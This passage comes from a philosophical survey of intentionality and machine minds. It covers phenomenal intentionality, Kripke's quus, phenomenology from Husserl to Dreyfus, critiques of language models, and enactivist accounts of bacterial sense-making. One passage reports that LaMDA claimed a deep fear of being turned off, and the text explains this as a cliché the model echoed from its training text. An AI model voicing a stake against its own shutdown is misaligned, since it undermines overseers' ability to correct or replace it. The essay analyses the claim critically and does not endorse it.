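The phrase "could be conscious" is hard to define. In a loose enough sense, even an amoeba could be conscious. Kriegel suggests it means that the laws of psychology allow the state to be conscious. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore doubt that any reading is both plausible and, as Searle intends, in conflict with cognitive science. Their example is a word on the tip of the tongue. On one theory, the word's entry in memory is active, but not enough to reach consciousness. Once it crosses that threshold, its effects change so much that the conscious state may be a new state rather than the old one made conscious. They also object that Searle never explains why potential consciousness, rather than some other property, should determine whether a state has intentionality.

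If the principle were true, it would rule out machine minds and also the mental rules that many psychologists use to explain vision and grammar, which people are said to follow without ever being able to become aware of them. Searle says that there are no such rules, only neural mechanisms that produce the patterns the rules describe. A machine whose states could never become conscious would be in the same position as those parts of a human brain.

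### Duplicates in experience

Later philosophers start from conscious states. Phenomenal intentionality is the aboutness a state has simply because of what it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes the weak thesis that some aboutness is phenomenal from the strong thesis that all of it is. Most supporters hold the moderate thesis that all other aboutness derives at least partly from the phenomenal kind.

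Horgan and Tienson argue for phenomenal intentionality by imagining a being whose experience, throughout its existence, is exactly like yours. They assume nothing else about it, so it could be a brain in a vat, fed signals by a computer.

1. Ann has the experience of seeing a picture that hangs crooked. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of her and it is crooked. Her duplicate's experience has the same condition, although in the vat there is no picture and the experience is wrong.
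2. Both accept what they seem to see. Each may then seem to fetch a spirit level and check. So they share beliefs about what they perceive.
3. Both also wonder whether to cook meatloaf, or hope that someone isn't angry. These thoughts are alike in experience too, so the two share many beliefs and wishes about things they do not perceive.
4. Experience is all that we assumed they have in common, so experience alone determines this shared content.

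The first step is attractive because it is hard to describe what seeing a crooked picture is like without mentioning a picture. But content and experience might go together because content produces the experience, a possibility Brie Gertler raised against a related argument by Charles Siewert. Those who explain content by a history of selection or learning will reject the first step. They already deny that Swampman's states are about rain, and they can say the same of a brain that has always been in a vat, if it lacks the right history. Werner (2015), in *Character (Alone) Doesn't Count*, uses a case modelled on Twin Earth to argue that two people with identical experiences can differ in the content that experience supposedly determines.

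Horgan and Tienson accept the externalist claim that what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, although this seems to count against their view. When Ann thinks about Bill Clinton, her thought is about him, while her double on Twin Earth is thinking about another man and the brain in the vat is thinking about nobody. They hold that experience determines what someone would have to be like to be the person the thought is about, and that the thinker's surroundings determine who, if anyone, that person is. Brian Loar, another founder of the programme, also held that reference depends on external relations. He thought experience explains how a thought can *purport* to refer even when there is nothing for it to refer to.

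Kripke's examples are a problem for this division of labour. Luke has only false information about Peano and still refers to him, so the person a thought is about need not fit what the thinker believes. A defender can reply that the relevant description is something like "the man people around here call Peano". That would rescue the theory, but it is doubtful that such a description is part of what Luke's thought is like for him.

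### Rabbits, plus and quus

Another argument claims that only experience can make content determinate. Kripke invented an operation called "quus" to show how hard it is to say what someone means by "plus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Suppose Ann has never added a number as large as 57. All her sums so far fit quus as well as they fit plus, although 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5. What she *would* answer doesn't settle which operation she means either, because she would die before she finished reading some numbers, and she sometimes makes mistakes. Someone could invent another operation that fits all her tendencies, including the errors.

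Supporters of phenomenal intentionality say that Ann plainly means plus and thinks about rabbits, not attached rabbit parts. If causes, behaviour and brain states fit both interpretations, something else must determine which is correct. Horgan and Tienson say that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". Woodward likewise argues that theories which appeal only to the functional roles of inner states cannot explain why our thoughts have determinate content.

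Some philosophers would deny that there is any determinacy to explain. Quine thought translation is indeterminate in this way, and Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles whether Jones's thoughts are about horses or schmorses. Adam Pautz points out that the argument's supporters, who do accept determinacy, must reject physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix everything about the mind. Suppose that all the physical facts leave Ann's meaning open, while her experience settles it. If the physical facts settled what her experience is like, they would settle her meaning too, so they cannot settle what her experience is like.

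The appeal to conscious experience also works much better for Quine's rabbits than for Kripke's quus. Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a special experience, and asked how that could help. If Ann had a distinctive headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she could not tell from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. A defender must say that the experience of meaning plus, unlike a headache, somehow already includes the right answer to every sum, which is close to what the argument was meant to explain.

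The network that learned addition modulo 113 avoids part of Kripke's problem. Researchers could check every possible sum, leaving no untested sum on which a rival operation could differ. Quine's problem remains, since the network's activity could stand for either numbers or angles.

### Whether thinking has its own feel

The determinacy argument, and the third step of the argument from duplicates, require thoughts to have a felt character that differs with their content. Philosophers debate whether thoughts have such a character under the name "cognitive phenomenology". Galen Strawson asks us to imagine two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Horgan and Tienson use ambiguous sentences. For example, "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see one's relatives or about relatives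 who come to stay, and they say that the two readings feel different even when the words sound the same.

Critics accept that there is a difference but attribute it to mental images, emotions or inner speech. One reading may bring to mind a long drive, and the other a guest on the sofa. Horgan and Tienson reply that someone absorbed in conversation can reach for a tool in a cupboard, aware that it is there, without putting this into words. But that person may still have a faint image of the tool. When Robert Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was president, he imagined hearing and seeing bits of a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing "Bush-like".

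Angela Mendelovici proposed a case that controls for mental images. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon a million, and both look like circles. In her example, someone mistakenly calls chiliagons "megagons". When she thinks about a chiliagon, she may have the same picture and the same word in mind as someone thinking about a megagon. If the two thoughts feel different, images and words cannot explain the difference. The case is well designed, but it is far from obvious that the thoughts do feel different, and because they belong to different people, nobody can compare them by introspection.

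Mendelovici thinks, as Loar did, that the feel of thinking is too thin to account for everything we say people think, even though both support the phenomenal intentionality programme. If they are right, experience may explain how seeing a red cup is about something red, but it does not by itself explain how a thought about democracy is about democracy.

### Beliefs that nobody is experiencing

A person can believe for years that monkeys like bananas while rarely thinking about it. No supporter of phenomenal intentionality seems to claim that such a belief feels like anything. Strawson and Mendelovici conclude that it has no content of its own, and that having it is only a matter of being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. Searle accepts that the belief has content but derives that content from the same dispositions.

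Both proposals have trouble with people whose conduct conflicts with their conscious thoughts. A manager might sincerely think that women are as able as men but always promote men over better-qualified women. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, although he is disposed to think the opposite.

Kriegel's later theory handles this case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every other fact about the world, and its own conscious states are the source of the content it ascribes. The theory resembles Dennett's intentional stance, with consciousness added to the interpreter. The definition doesn't require the interpreted system to be conscious. On this view, a coding agent without any experience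 could have states about a file, but their intentionality would be derived.

### Understanding without consciousness

*Understanding without Consciousness* argues that language models understand without being conscious. It distinguishes the structure of meanings from conscious access to that structure. Groups, for example, had many properties that nobody had thought of when Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical concept. The paper concludes that meaning extends beyond anyone's experience, and it holds that a system that responds to the structure of meaning understands, whether or not it feels anything. The example supports the first claim better than the second. Groups have their properties whether or not anyone understands them, so the example does not show what understanding them requires.

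In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2024) takes the opposite view. He accepts that cameras, bodies and human feedback may improve how a system uses symbols, but says they do not explain why the symbols should mean anything *for* the system. He argues that a mind must add the meaning, since the ink in the well-known drawing of a vase or two faces stays the same whichever one people see.

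Colin McGinn had made a similar point about perception, and Kriegel develops it. Tracks in the snow carry information about a thief's route even if nobody notices them. A conscious experience of a laptop does more, because it presents the laptop *to* someone. McGinn and Masi identify something that a mere carrier of information lacks, but they have not shown that aboutness requires it. Someone who explains aboutness by information and function will say that McGinn and Masi have described consciousness instead. Brandl argues in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience* that two other attempts to show that information-based theories are fundamentally flawed have the same fault, because both assume what they need to prove.

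Whether thought requires consciousness is a different question from whether it requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argues that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that think but cannot sense anything. Such a being might work on problems about prime numbers. Chalmers accepts that there would be significant limits on what it could think, and it plausibly could not think about what red looks like. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, but he doesn't argue that they do.

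A pure thinker is a being that thinks but has no perceptions or other sensory states. Whether experience could be the source of its thoughts depends on whether thinking has its own feel. Loar and Pautz in effect restrict phenomenal intentionality to sensory states, including perception, so on their view a pure thinker would have no source of content. Horgan and Tienson can allow for a pure thinker because they hold that a thought can have content through its own felt character.

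### The hieroglyph copier

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, concludes that consciousness, even together with purposeful action, is not enough for a system's symbols to have meaning of the system's own. The paper describes a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but only someone else, such as an Egyptologist, could read the result. If Krzanowski is right, a language model could be conscious and still not understand what it says, contrary to what people sometimes assume.

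The case shows that being conscious is not enough for understanding the signs one produces. The man in the Chinese room illustrates the same point, since he is conscious too. But the copier's case does not refute the claim that experience always brings *some* aboutness with it. The copier sees a reed pen, a sheet of papyrus and a sign shaped like an owl, and those experiences are about what he sees. Horgan and Tienson never claimed that having such experiences would also be enough for him to understand Egyptian.

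Krzanowski says the copier lacks commitment to a content that can be right or wrong for him. He thinks language models lack this too, because they produce text by optimising probabilities. Inferring this from training looks like the redescription fallacy. But the copier is a useful model of how a language model might have experiences unrelated to the meaning of its words, as a person may hum a tune while copying signs.

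### What would follow for machines

If consciousness is necessary for original intentionality, an unconscious machine would have no thoughts of its own, however well it performed. The Othello network's states would guide its moves without being about the board, except perhaps in a derived sense. The machine's answers could still be reliable, and its words could still refer through their history of use by human speakers. Researchers could still use probes and interventions to predict what it will do, but they would have to find out whether it is conscious before they could find out whether it thinks about anything. Searle's version of the requirement, that each intentional state be able to become conscious, is far more demanding than a requirement that the machine have some experience or other.

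If consciousness is sufficient for aboutness, then any conscious machine has some states that are about something, though machines without consciousness might have such states too. We could not learn from a test that showed only that a machine was conscious what its states are about, or whether it understands a conversation. Its experience might present only flashes of colour or, if thinking has its own feel, the subject under discussion.

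Consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for intentionality. Whether a machine's states are about rain would then depend on factors such as their causes, their functions and what the machine can do with them. Understanding a subject such as love or grief might still require experience.

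## Intentionality as lived experience in phenomenology

Many phenomenologists think it is a mistake to start by assuming that intentionality belongs to states with contents. Nearly all the philosophers who trace intentionality to consciousness, causes, functions or patterns of behaviour make this assumption, though they disagree about what gives a mental state its content.

If Ann believes that there is a cup on the kitchen table, analytic philosophers treat her belief as a state with a certain content, which they can separate from the way she lives through it. Her brother's belief can have the same content, and perhaps a machine's can too. Analytic philosophers judge from outside whether a state has that content, by looking at behaviour, causal history or what goes on inside the believer. Phenomenologists can accept that Ann's belief has a correctness condition. They object that analytic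 philosophers arrive at this "state with a content" by abstracting from something they have not described, which is Ann's involvement with the cup in a kitchen where she wants her breakfast, and then ask whether a machine has what remains.

The objection applies to some analytic philosophers more than others. Horgan and Tienson also start from experience, but they think a brain in a vat could have all the same experiences as Ann. Many phenomenologists doubt that anyone can separate experience from a body and a world in this way.

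### Seeing the cup

For Husserl, every experience points past itself to an object. *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature*, a paper on the philosophy of physics, quotes his phrase for this, "intending-beyond-itself". Ann, still in bed, thinks of the blue cup she left on the kitchen table. Husserl calls this an empty intention, because she means the cup but does not have it before her. When she comes into the kitchen and sees it, the perception fulfils her intention, and the cup is present to her "in the flesh". If her brother has put it away, the intention is disappointed. Ann experiences the match or mismatch herself, so she does not need an observer to compare her thought with the world.

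Even when Ann is looking at the cup, most of it is out of sight. She sees a cup rather than a curved blue surface because she expects it to have a back and an inside. Husserl called these further aspects the object's inner horizon. Its outer horizon is everything around it that Ann is not attending to but that still affects how the cup looks to her, such as the table, the room and the time of day.

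Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, gives an example of how expectations shape perception. You reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake. The first sip tastes neither of water nor of milk, and you want to spit it out. Once you realise it is milk, it tastes of milk, and you can tell whether it is fresh. Dreyfus concludes that what we take the whole to be determines how its features seem, so we do not work out what the whole is from neutral features.

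### Using the cup

Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, thought that looking at things was a poor model for most of our dealings with them. While Ann drinks her tea, she hardly notices the cup. It is "ready-to-hand", something she drinks from. If the handle comes off, she stops to examine the cup, which becomes "present-at-hand", an object with a shape and a weight.

A cup is a cup only in relation to things like tea, kettles, tables, breakfasts and guests, and Heidegger calls such a network of uses and purposes a world. According to *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), he held that things show up as meaningful within this network, and that mood, concern and a sense of past and future shape how they do so. To understand a cup, in Heidegger's sense, is to know how to deal with it and the things around it, some of which matter more than others. Someone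 who had never seen people drink could measure the cup exactly and still not understand it. Of the three senses of "understand" that apply to machines, this is closest to seeing what matters in a situation, and Heidegger thought the other kinds of understanding derive from it.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty put the body at the centre of this account. Ann's fingers open to roughly the width of the cup before they touch it, though she has not measured anything. Her hand is already directed at the cup, and Merleau-Ponty regards this as a form of intentionality that does not depend on a thought guiding the hand. In one of his examples, which Dreyfus takes up, a person can learn to feel silk only by learning to move a hand over it in a certain way. We can also recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance, without comparing lists of features. Ann adjusts her grip until she holds the cup comfortably,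 which Merleau-Ponty would call getting the best grasp of it. The best grasp depends on what she is doing, so nobody could define it once and for all.

Merleau-Ponty gave a similar account of speech. As Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026) explain in *Algorithms, language, and poetry*, he distinguished "spoken speech", the stock of words and phrases a community already has, from "speaking speech", which draws on that stock to say something new and so changes the stock. Suppose Ann tries to tell her brother why she dislikes drinking from their late mother's cup. She may start without a finished thought, and on Merleau-Ponty's view her thought takes shape as she speaks.

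### Four assumptions about the mind

Dreyfus taught at MIT in the 1960s, when researchers there were promising machines with human-level intelligence. He compared their early successes with the stagnation that followed and argued that their continuing optimism rested on four assumptions.

1. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches. Dreyfus replied that this was an empirical claim and that the evidence was turning against it. If the rate at which a neuron fires carries the information, the brain works more like an analogue device.
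2. The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. Dreyfus pointed out that astronomers use equations to describe how planets move, but the planets do not solve equations to stay in orbit. A rule can likewise describe what people do without their following it, even unconsciously.
3. The epistemological assumption is that people can express everything they understand in formal rules. Dreyfus objected that we often understand remarks that break the rules of the language. He added that a computer could simulate the physics of the brain without using any rules by which a person thinks.
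4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. But whether a cup is clean enough, for example, depends on who wants it and what for.

The second assumption bears most directly on intentionality. On this assumption, thinking is what Dreyfus calls "a third-person process", in which it makes no difference whether the thinker is involved in anything. Here Dreyfus applies the phenomenologists' objection to a research programme.

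### Finding the facts that matter

Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at MIT, estimated that great intelligence would require about a million facts. The programs of the time had far fewer. Ross Quillian tried to store the meanings of words in one large network, but after two years his program contained definitions of only 50 or 60 words.

Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts are relevant. Suppose Ann's tea tastes of soap. It is relevant that her brother washed the cup, but not that the cup is blue, was a present or is heavier than a spoon. A program that checks every fact in turn will get slower as it learns more. One could add rules about which facts to check, but the program would then need further rules about when those apply, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this problem because they never start from a set of neutral facts. Ann is thirsty, has a body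 that can drink, and is at home in her kitchen, so she already experiences some things as mattering.

He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like ours. But he doubted that a digital computer running explicit rules could do what such an agent does.

### Dreyfus's record

In 1965, Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a particular chess program five years earlier. According to Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Many people mistakenly believe he predicted that no computer would ever play good chess. He did, however, call chess "uncomputable" in practice, and in 1967 he lost to a program from MIT. Martin and Williams also reconstruct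 his reasoning.

1. To play chess at the highest level, a computer would have to search every continuation, use a formula that gives the winning move, or narrow its search with rules of thumb.
2. It cannot search every continuation, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games.
3. Nobody has a formula for chess like the one that guarantees a win at nim, a game played with rows of matchsticks.
4. Rules of thumb have exceptions, and experts cannot turn their sense of when to break them into further rules.
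5. So chess at that level is out of a computer's reach in practice.

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched an enormous number of positions and also drew on a library of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position appeared in the library, Deep Blue gave extra weight to moves that strong players had chosen and won with. Martin and Williams say that Dreyfus had overlooked this option. Experts may be unable to put their skill into rules, but they leave records of it that a machine can use directly. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT as a later case of the same thing. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to play superb chess using only games against itself, so the skill need not come from people.

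Dreyfus was more clearly wrong about speech. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a machine that types what people say, and that further progress was unlikely, because we hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning we expect. Dictation software is now common. Schuering and Schmid say in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts. Language models also handle much of the relevance problem in practice. For example, if a user says their tea tastes of soap, a chatbot will probably ask how the cup was washed, not what colour it is.

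Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules has lasted better. The systems that succeeded were mostly neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote, and he had already remarked in 1972 that a program simulating a network of neurons would not be the kind he was criticising. *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) loses this distinction when it describes ChatGPT as "merely following rules", which can only mean that it runs on a computer. But Dreyfus had also argued that a digital computer, because it lacks a body, could not treat the parts of a situation in light of the whole. Attention in a language model does something like this when it revises the vector for "bat" according to the words before it.

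His description of human understanding may still be right. Things matter to Ann, and the success of chatbots doesn't show that anything matters to them. But he had offered the description partly as the best explanation of why AI kept failing. Machines can now do many of the things they were failing to do then, so his account has to be defended without that support.

### The dispute with Searle

Searle also thinks that understanding rests on something no program contains. *Intentionality and Background* (Negru, 2013) explains that, for Searle, an intentional state represents its conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever would make a belief true or fulfil a desire. It can do so only if the person has what he calls the Background, a set of abilities and habits that do not represent anything. If Ann's brother asks her to put the cup on the table, she will stand it upright and within his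 reach, though he has not told her to do either. More detailed instructions would not remove the need for a Background, because Ann would have to interpret those too. Searle concludes that understanding must eventually rest on abilities that are not representations.

Dreyfus accepted this but disagreed with Searle about action. On Searle's view, reaching for the cup is an action only if a representation of the goal accompanies the movement and helps to cause it. Dreyfus thought this was true of deliberate action but not of most of what we do. While Ann talks to her brother, she drinks, shifts her grip and puts the cup down without having any of these goals in mind. If the cup feels awkward in her hand, she moves her fingers until it no longer does. Dreyfus called this "ongoing coping", and held that it is a more basic kind of intentionality than belief and makes belief possible. Following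 Heidegger, he also held that the Background is a person's familiarity with a world, rather than a set of capacities, as Searle described it.

Searle replied that phenomenologists can give only an incomplete description of how things appear to us, and that explaining intentionality requires logical analysis. Ann would be startled if her hand closed on nothing, which suggests that her movement has a condition of satisfaction even though she is unaware of it. Dreyfus could answer that an uncomfortable grip can prompt Ann to adjust it without her representing a comfortable one. Both accounts fit what Ann does, so the example does not decide between them.

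If Dreyfus is right, researchers could identify all the content of a network's internal states and still miss the more basic kind of intentionality. But neither Dreyfus's argument nor Searle's shows that a machine could not have a background of its own. Searle's argument shows that know-how cannot consist entirely of instructions that someone has to interpret. A trained network's weights are not such instructions, because the network does not interpret them.

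### Patterns that experience leaves in text

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs accept that practical advances have made some classic criticisms of AI obsolete. They think critics like Dreyfus made the same mistake as AI enthusiasts in assuming that humanlike behaviour requires a humanlike mind. On that assumption, a chatbot that converses like a human must have a mind. Durt and colleagues give up the assumption and look for another explanation of fluent text.

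According to Durt and colleagues, people speak in the course of living, for instance to complain, to comfort someone or to make sense of what has happened to them. As they do so, they form habits about which words go together and which replies suit which remarks. These habits make up a shared language, which then guides what people say next. Durt and colleagues compare this language to a glove that many moving hands have shaped, and which in turn shapes the movements of the next hand. Writing preserves some of these patterns, and a language model extracts them from its training text and recombines them. Readers can make sense of the result because it follows patterns they use themselves, and they supply the missing context. Durt and colleagues compare the model's output to an empty, electronically controlled glove that moves as if a living hand were inside it.

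They tested this with a question from a Covid survey, which asked whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having more intrusive thoughts about the virus. A person might have written the same, but GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic. They give a similar explanation of why Google's model LaMDA said it had a very deep fear of being turned off, which helped convince one of the company's engineers that it was sentient. Computers that fear being shut down are a science fiction cliché, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We easily overlook such clichés, partly because we repeat so many ourselves.

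Durt and colleagues have a good argument against treating a chatbot's talk of feelings as evidence that it feels anything. If people's descriptions of their own fears are enough to explain the chatbot's words, those words give us little reason to suppose that it is also afraid. This does not show that the chatbot feels no fear, and Durt and colleagues need the further principle that we should not posit experience where a simpler explanation will do.

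The argument works less well for understanding than for feelings. It is easy to explain how a model could get the words "I'm afraid" from other people's expressions of fear. It is harder to explain in the same way how a system finds a mathematical construction better than any previously known. Durt and colleagues could say that the system recombined patterns, but the network that learned to add on a circle also did that, and it ended up with a general method. If "recombining patterns" includes finding such methods, it does not rule out every kind of understanding.

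Several recent authors develop the same thought. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* says that a transformer becomes fluent by exploiting the traces that lived relations leave in language. Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés argue that any computational treatment of language depends on an earlier power of embodied expression that it can never exhaust. They are probably right that there would be no language models without speakers, but a child's speech also depends on earlier speakers, and the child can still say something new.

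*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) goes further and argues that attention can treat words only as present-at-hand, because it calculates with their measurable properties. The paper calls its use of some of Heidegger's terms analogical, and here the analogy seems to mix two levels of description. A physiologist can describe Ann's brain entirely in measurable quantities while Ann is absorbed in drinking her tea, so we cannot infer from how a system's parts work that the whole system only calculates.

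### Husserl as a forerunner of AI

Phenomenologists do not all agree that their tradition counts against AI. Dreyfus himself aligned Husserl with AI. Husserl thought that an experience presents its object through a meaning, which he called the noema. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that the noema resembles a program in one crucial respect, because it exists in the mind independently of the experience it organises, though he acknowledged that Husserl did not think of it as an explicit rule. Ten years later he described Husserl as the father of then-current research in cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. Other readers of Husserl disagree, and say that the noema of Ann's perception is the cup as she perceives it, not something in her mind.

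Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Husserl to respond to M. Beatrice Fazi, who argues that a language model combines its representations into a world of its own, closed off from ours. Husserl describes someone walking around a tree, whose successive views come together as views of one tree before the person reflects on them. Denson suggests that something similar happens when a model combines its vectors, though no self does the combining. On his account, the resulting words are about the same world that we talk about. He does not claim that the model is a subject, and he leaves open whether such combining is enough for having a world at all.

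On Husserl's account of expectation, Ann expects the cup to have a back, and a listener expects a melody to continue in a certain way. A language model also continually predicts what comes next, but a text-only model predicts only more text and never perceives a cup. If such a model has intentions in Husserl's sense, all its intentions about cups are empty. Many of ours are too, such as our thoughts about distant galaxies or enriched uranium, but Husserl thought that we understand an empty intention by grasping what would fulfil it.

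### Studying experience from outside

Dennett thought that science could study lived experience without giving up the third-person point of view. He called his method heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone else's experience. The researcher records what a person says, interprets it as a set of claims, and compiles a description of how the world seems to that person. The researcher first treats this description as a reader treats a novel, without deciding whether any of it is true, and then investigates what caused the person to say these things. Dennett treated people as authorities on how things seem to them but not on what is going on inside them. Ann can report anything she notices about what it is like to hold a cup, and the researcher will record it. But Dennett argued that she is in no better position than anyone else to know about any aspect of the experience she cannot notice.

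In 2007 Dreyfus and Sean Kelly replied that Dennett's method distorts what it records by turning everything into beliefs, because someone absorbed in a task does not have beliefs about it. When Ann's grip feels wrong, she feels drawn to change it, and they would say this pull is different from a belief that she ought to. Dennett could record her movements as well as her words, but he would still be describing the pull from outside.

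One could apply Dennett's method to GPT-3's answer about the pandemic, because the method deliberately does not assume that the speaker is conscious. The answer describes an anxious person's world quite coherently. The researcher would then ask what caused the answer. For a person, the explanation would include having lived through the pandemic, while for GPT-3 it would consist largely of what other people had written. On this point Dennett's method supports Durt and colleagues.

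### Learning a meaning and having one

Another reply is that phenomenologists confuse how people acquire meanings with what meanings are. Ann learned what cups are by drinking from them, but someone else might reach the same understanding another way, just as people can learn chess from a book or from a grandmother. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades giving a computer common-sense facts, cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind, had hardly ever used her hands, and had learned about the world largely from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings and a body that could move around. That is true, but his answer implies that understanding cups does not depend on handling them in the usual way.

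Phenomenologists can say that for most people, skill is part of perceiving a cup and not merely how they learned to perceive one. When Ann sees a cup, she expects that she could turn it round and find its other side, and this expectation is part of seeing it as a cup. The view is plausible for perception but much less so for thoughts about prime numbers.

The same doubt arises about the social side of language. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes an argument that Pinell bases on the work of Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger's who held that we understand things through a shared language and tradition. Pinell says that language models lack groundedness in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Whether they lack genuine understanding is the point in dispute. A model's training text contains a good deal of tradition,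 so Pinell must mean that a speaker has to belong to a tradition and not just draw on one.

### What would count as evidence

It is hard to say what would count as evidence of experience if fluent talk about it does not. Gouveia and Morujão (2024), in *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*, summarise several answers. Georg Northoff and Gouveia argue that human brains synchronise with processes in the body and the world, and that models such as ChatGPT do not, though future systems might. Researchers could test for this, but they would also need a reason to think that a subject of experience must have it. Veronica Cibotaru locates the difference in the human "life-world", and holds that human and artificial intelligence could be distinct even if they were identical in essence. If so, no discovery about a system's abilities or inner workings could settle the matter.

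Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés distinguish a functional body, which engineers design for some purpose, from a lived one, which feels and is vulnerable and mortal. A robot with cameras and hands has only the first kind. They add that no functional specification could fully capture living in a body. If this means that nothing a machine does could ever count in its favour, they have protected their conclusion from evidence instead of supporting it. An observer can at least check for mortality. A cup of water matters to Ann partly because she would die without anything to drink, and no present chatbot needs anything in that way.

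## Meaning and the needs of a living body

Enactivists think that all meaning grows out of bodily needs like Ann's need for water. Their view dates from 1991, when *The Embodied Mind*, by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, argued that scientific research on the mind and careful descriptions of lived experience should inform each other. Phenomenologists such as Merleau-Ponty had described how things matter to someone with a body. Enactivists add a biological account of why anything matters to a body, and they usually begin with bacteria.

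### A bacterium and its sugar

Many bacteria swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella, which push the cell forward like a propeller when they turn together. When they turn out of step, the cell tumbles at random. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes how a bacterium uses these movements to reach food. As the cell swims, it registers whether the sugar around it is increasing, and keeps going if it is. If the sugar starts to decrease, the cell tumbles until it happens to point in a better direction, then swims on.

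A chemist can describe a sucrose molecule completely without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. In *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, Thompson and Stapleton (2008) say that a bacterium turns its physical surroundings into an environment in which some things are good for it and others bad. They call this activity sense-making.

A thermostat also responds to changes around it, so enactivists need to say what a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks. Their answer is autonomy, which Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, define through a test that an observer could carry out. The observer interferes with one process after another and draws an arrow from *A* to *B* whenever stopping *A* makes *B* stop. For example, a new thermostat setting only changes the temperature of a room, but unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation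 altogether, so an arrow runs from the air conditioner to the regulation. A network *N* of processes is "operationally closed" if

for every process *p* in *N*, there are processes *q* and *r* in *N* such that *q* → *p* → *r*

The air conditioner fails this test, because regulating the room does nothing to keep the air conditioner running. A living cell passes because its membrane holds in the chemicals its metabolism needs, and its metabolism makes the materials that repair the membrane. A closed network may still depend on things outside it, as a plant depends on the sun.

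Di Paolo and Thompson add a second condition, precariousness, because some trivial computer models are operationally closed too. A process is precarious if it would inevitably stop without the rest of the network, whatever outside support remained. An autonomous system meets both conditions, so it is always running down and has to keep acting to compensate.

Autonomy alone does not guarantee sense-making. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that produce and repair their own membranes but have no metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings. A system that only rebuilt itself could fail only by ceasing to exist. A bacterium can also do better or worse while it survives, and it changes direction when conditions worsen, before they kill it. Sense-making requires this ability, which Di Paolo calls "adaptivity", as well as autonomy.

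Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that a bacterium's metabolism often affects whether it swims towards food. For decades biologists had assumed that bacteria do so whether or not they are hungry. In some species, cells are not attracted to a chemical that they cannot metabolise, even though it excites their sensors just as a nutrient does. Blocking the metabolism of one nutrient also stops cells from swimming towards that nutrient, but not towards others. These results show that the swimming depends on what the cell can use, but not that sugar means anything to the cell, because a biologist could report them all without mentioning meaning.

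### The simplest form of intentionality

Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, argues from self-production to cognition in five steps.

1. The simplest living thing is a network of chemical reactions inside a boundary, which keeps producing both itself and the boundary.
2. By producing itself, it becomes an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
3. An individual of this kind has a world of its own, made up of the things it can interact with.
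4. Things in that world attract or repel it, so it makes sense of its surroundings.
5. Acting on that basis is cognition, in a minimal sense.

Thompson also hypothesizes that intentionality arises from operational closure, and that a self-producing cell is the minimal case. On this view, the cell is directed at something beyond its present state, as Ann is when she wants the cup in the next room. Thompson takes this idea partly from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of an organism's "needful freedom". A cell is free of any particular molecules, because it constantly replaces them, but it must keep replacing them or die. Thompson doesn't think that sense-making requires consciousness, although the biologist Lynn Margulis suggested that even single cells are conscious.

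Margaret Boden objected that this confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replies that every living thing is adapted for as long as it survives, and that sense-making is the activity that keeps it adapted. The disagreement is partly about words, and Thompson and Stapleton say it does not matter whether we call what bacteria do "cognitive" or only "proto-cognitive".

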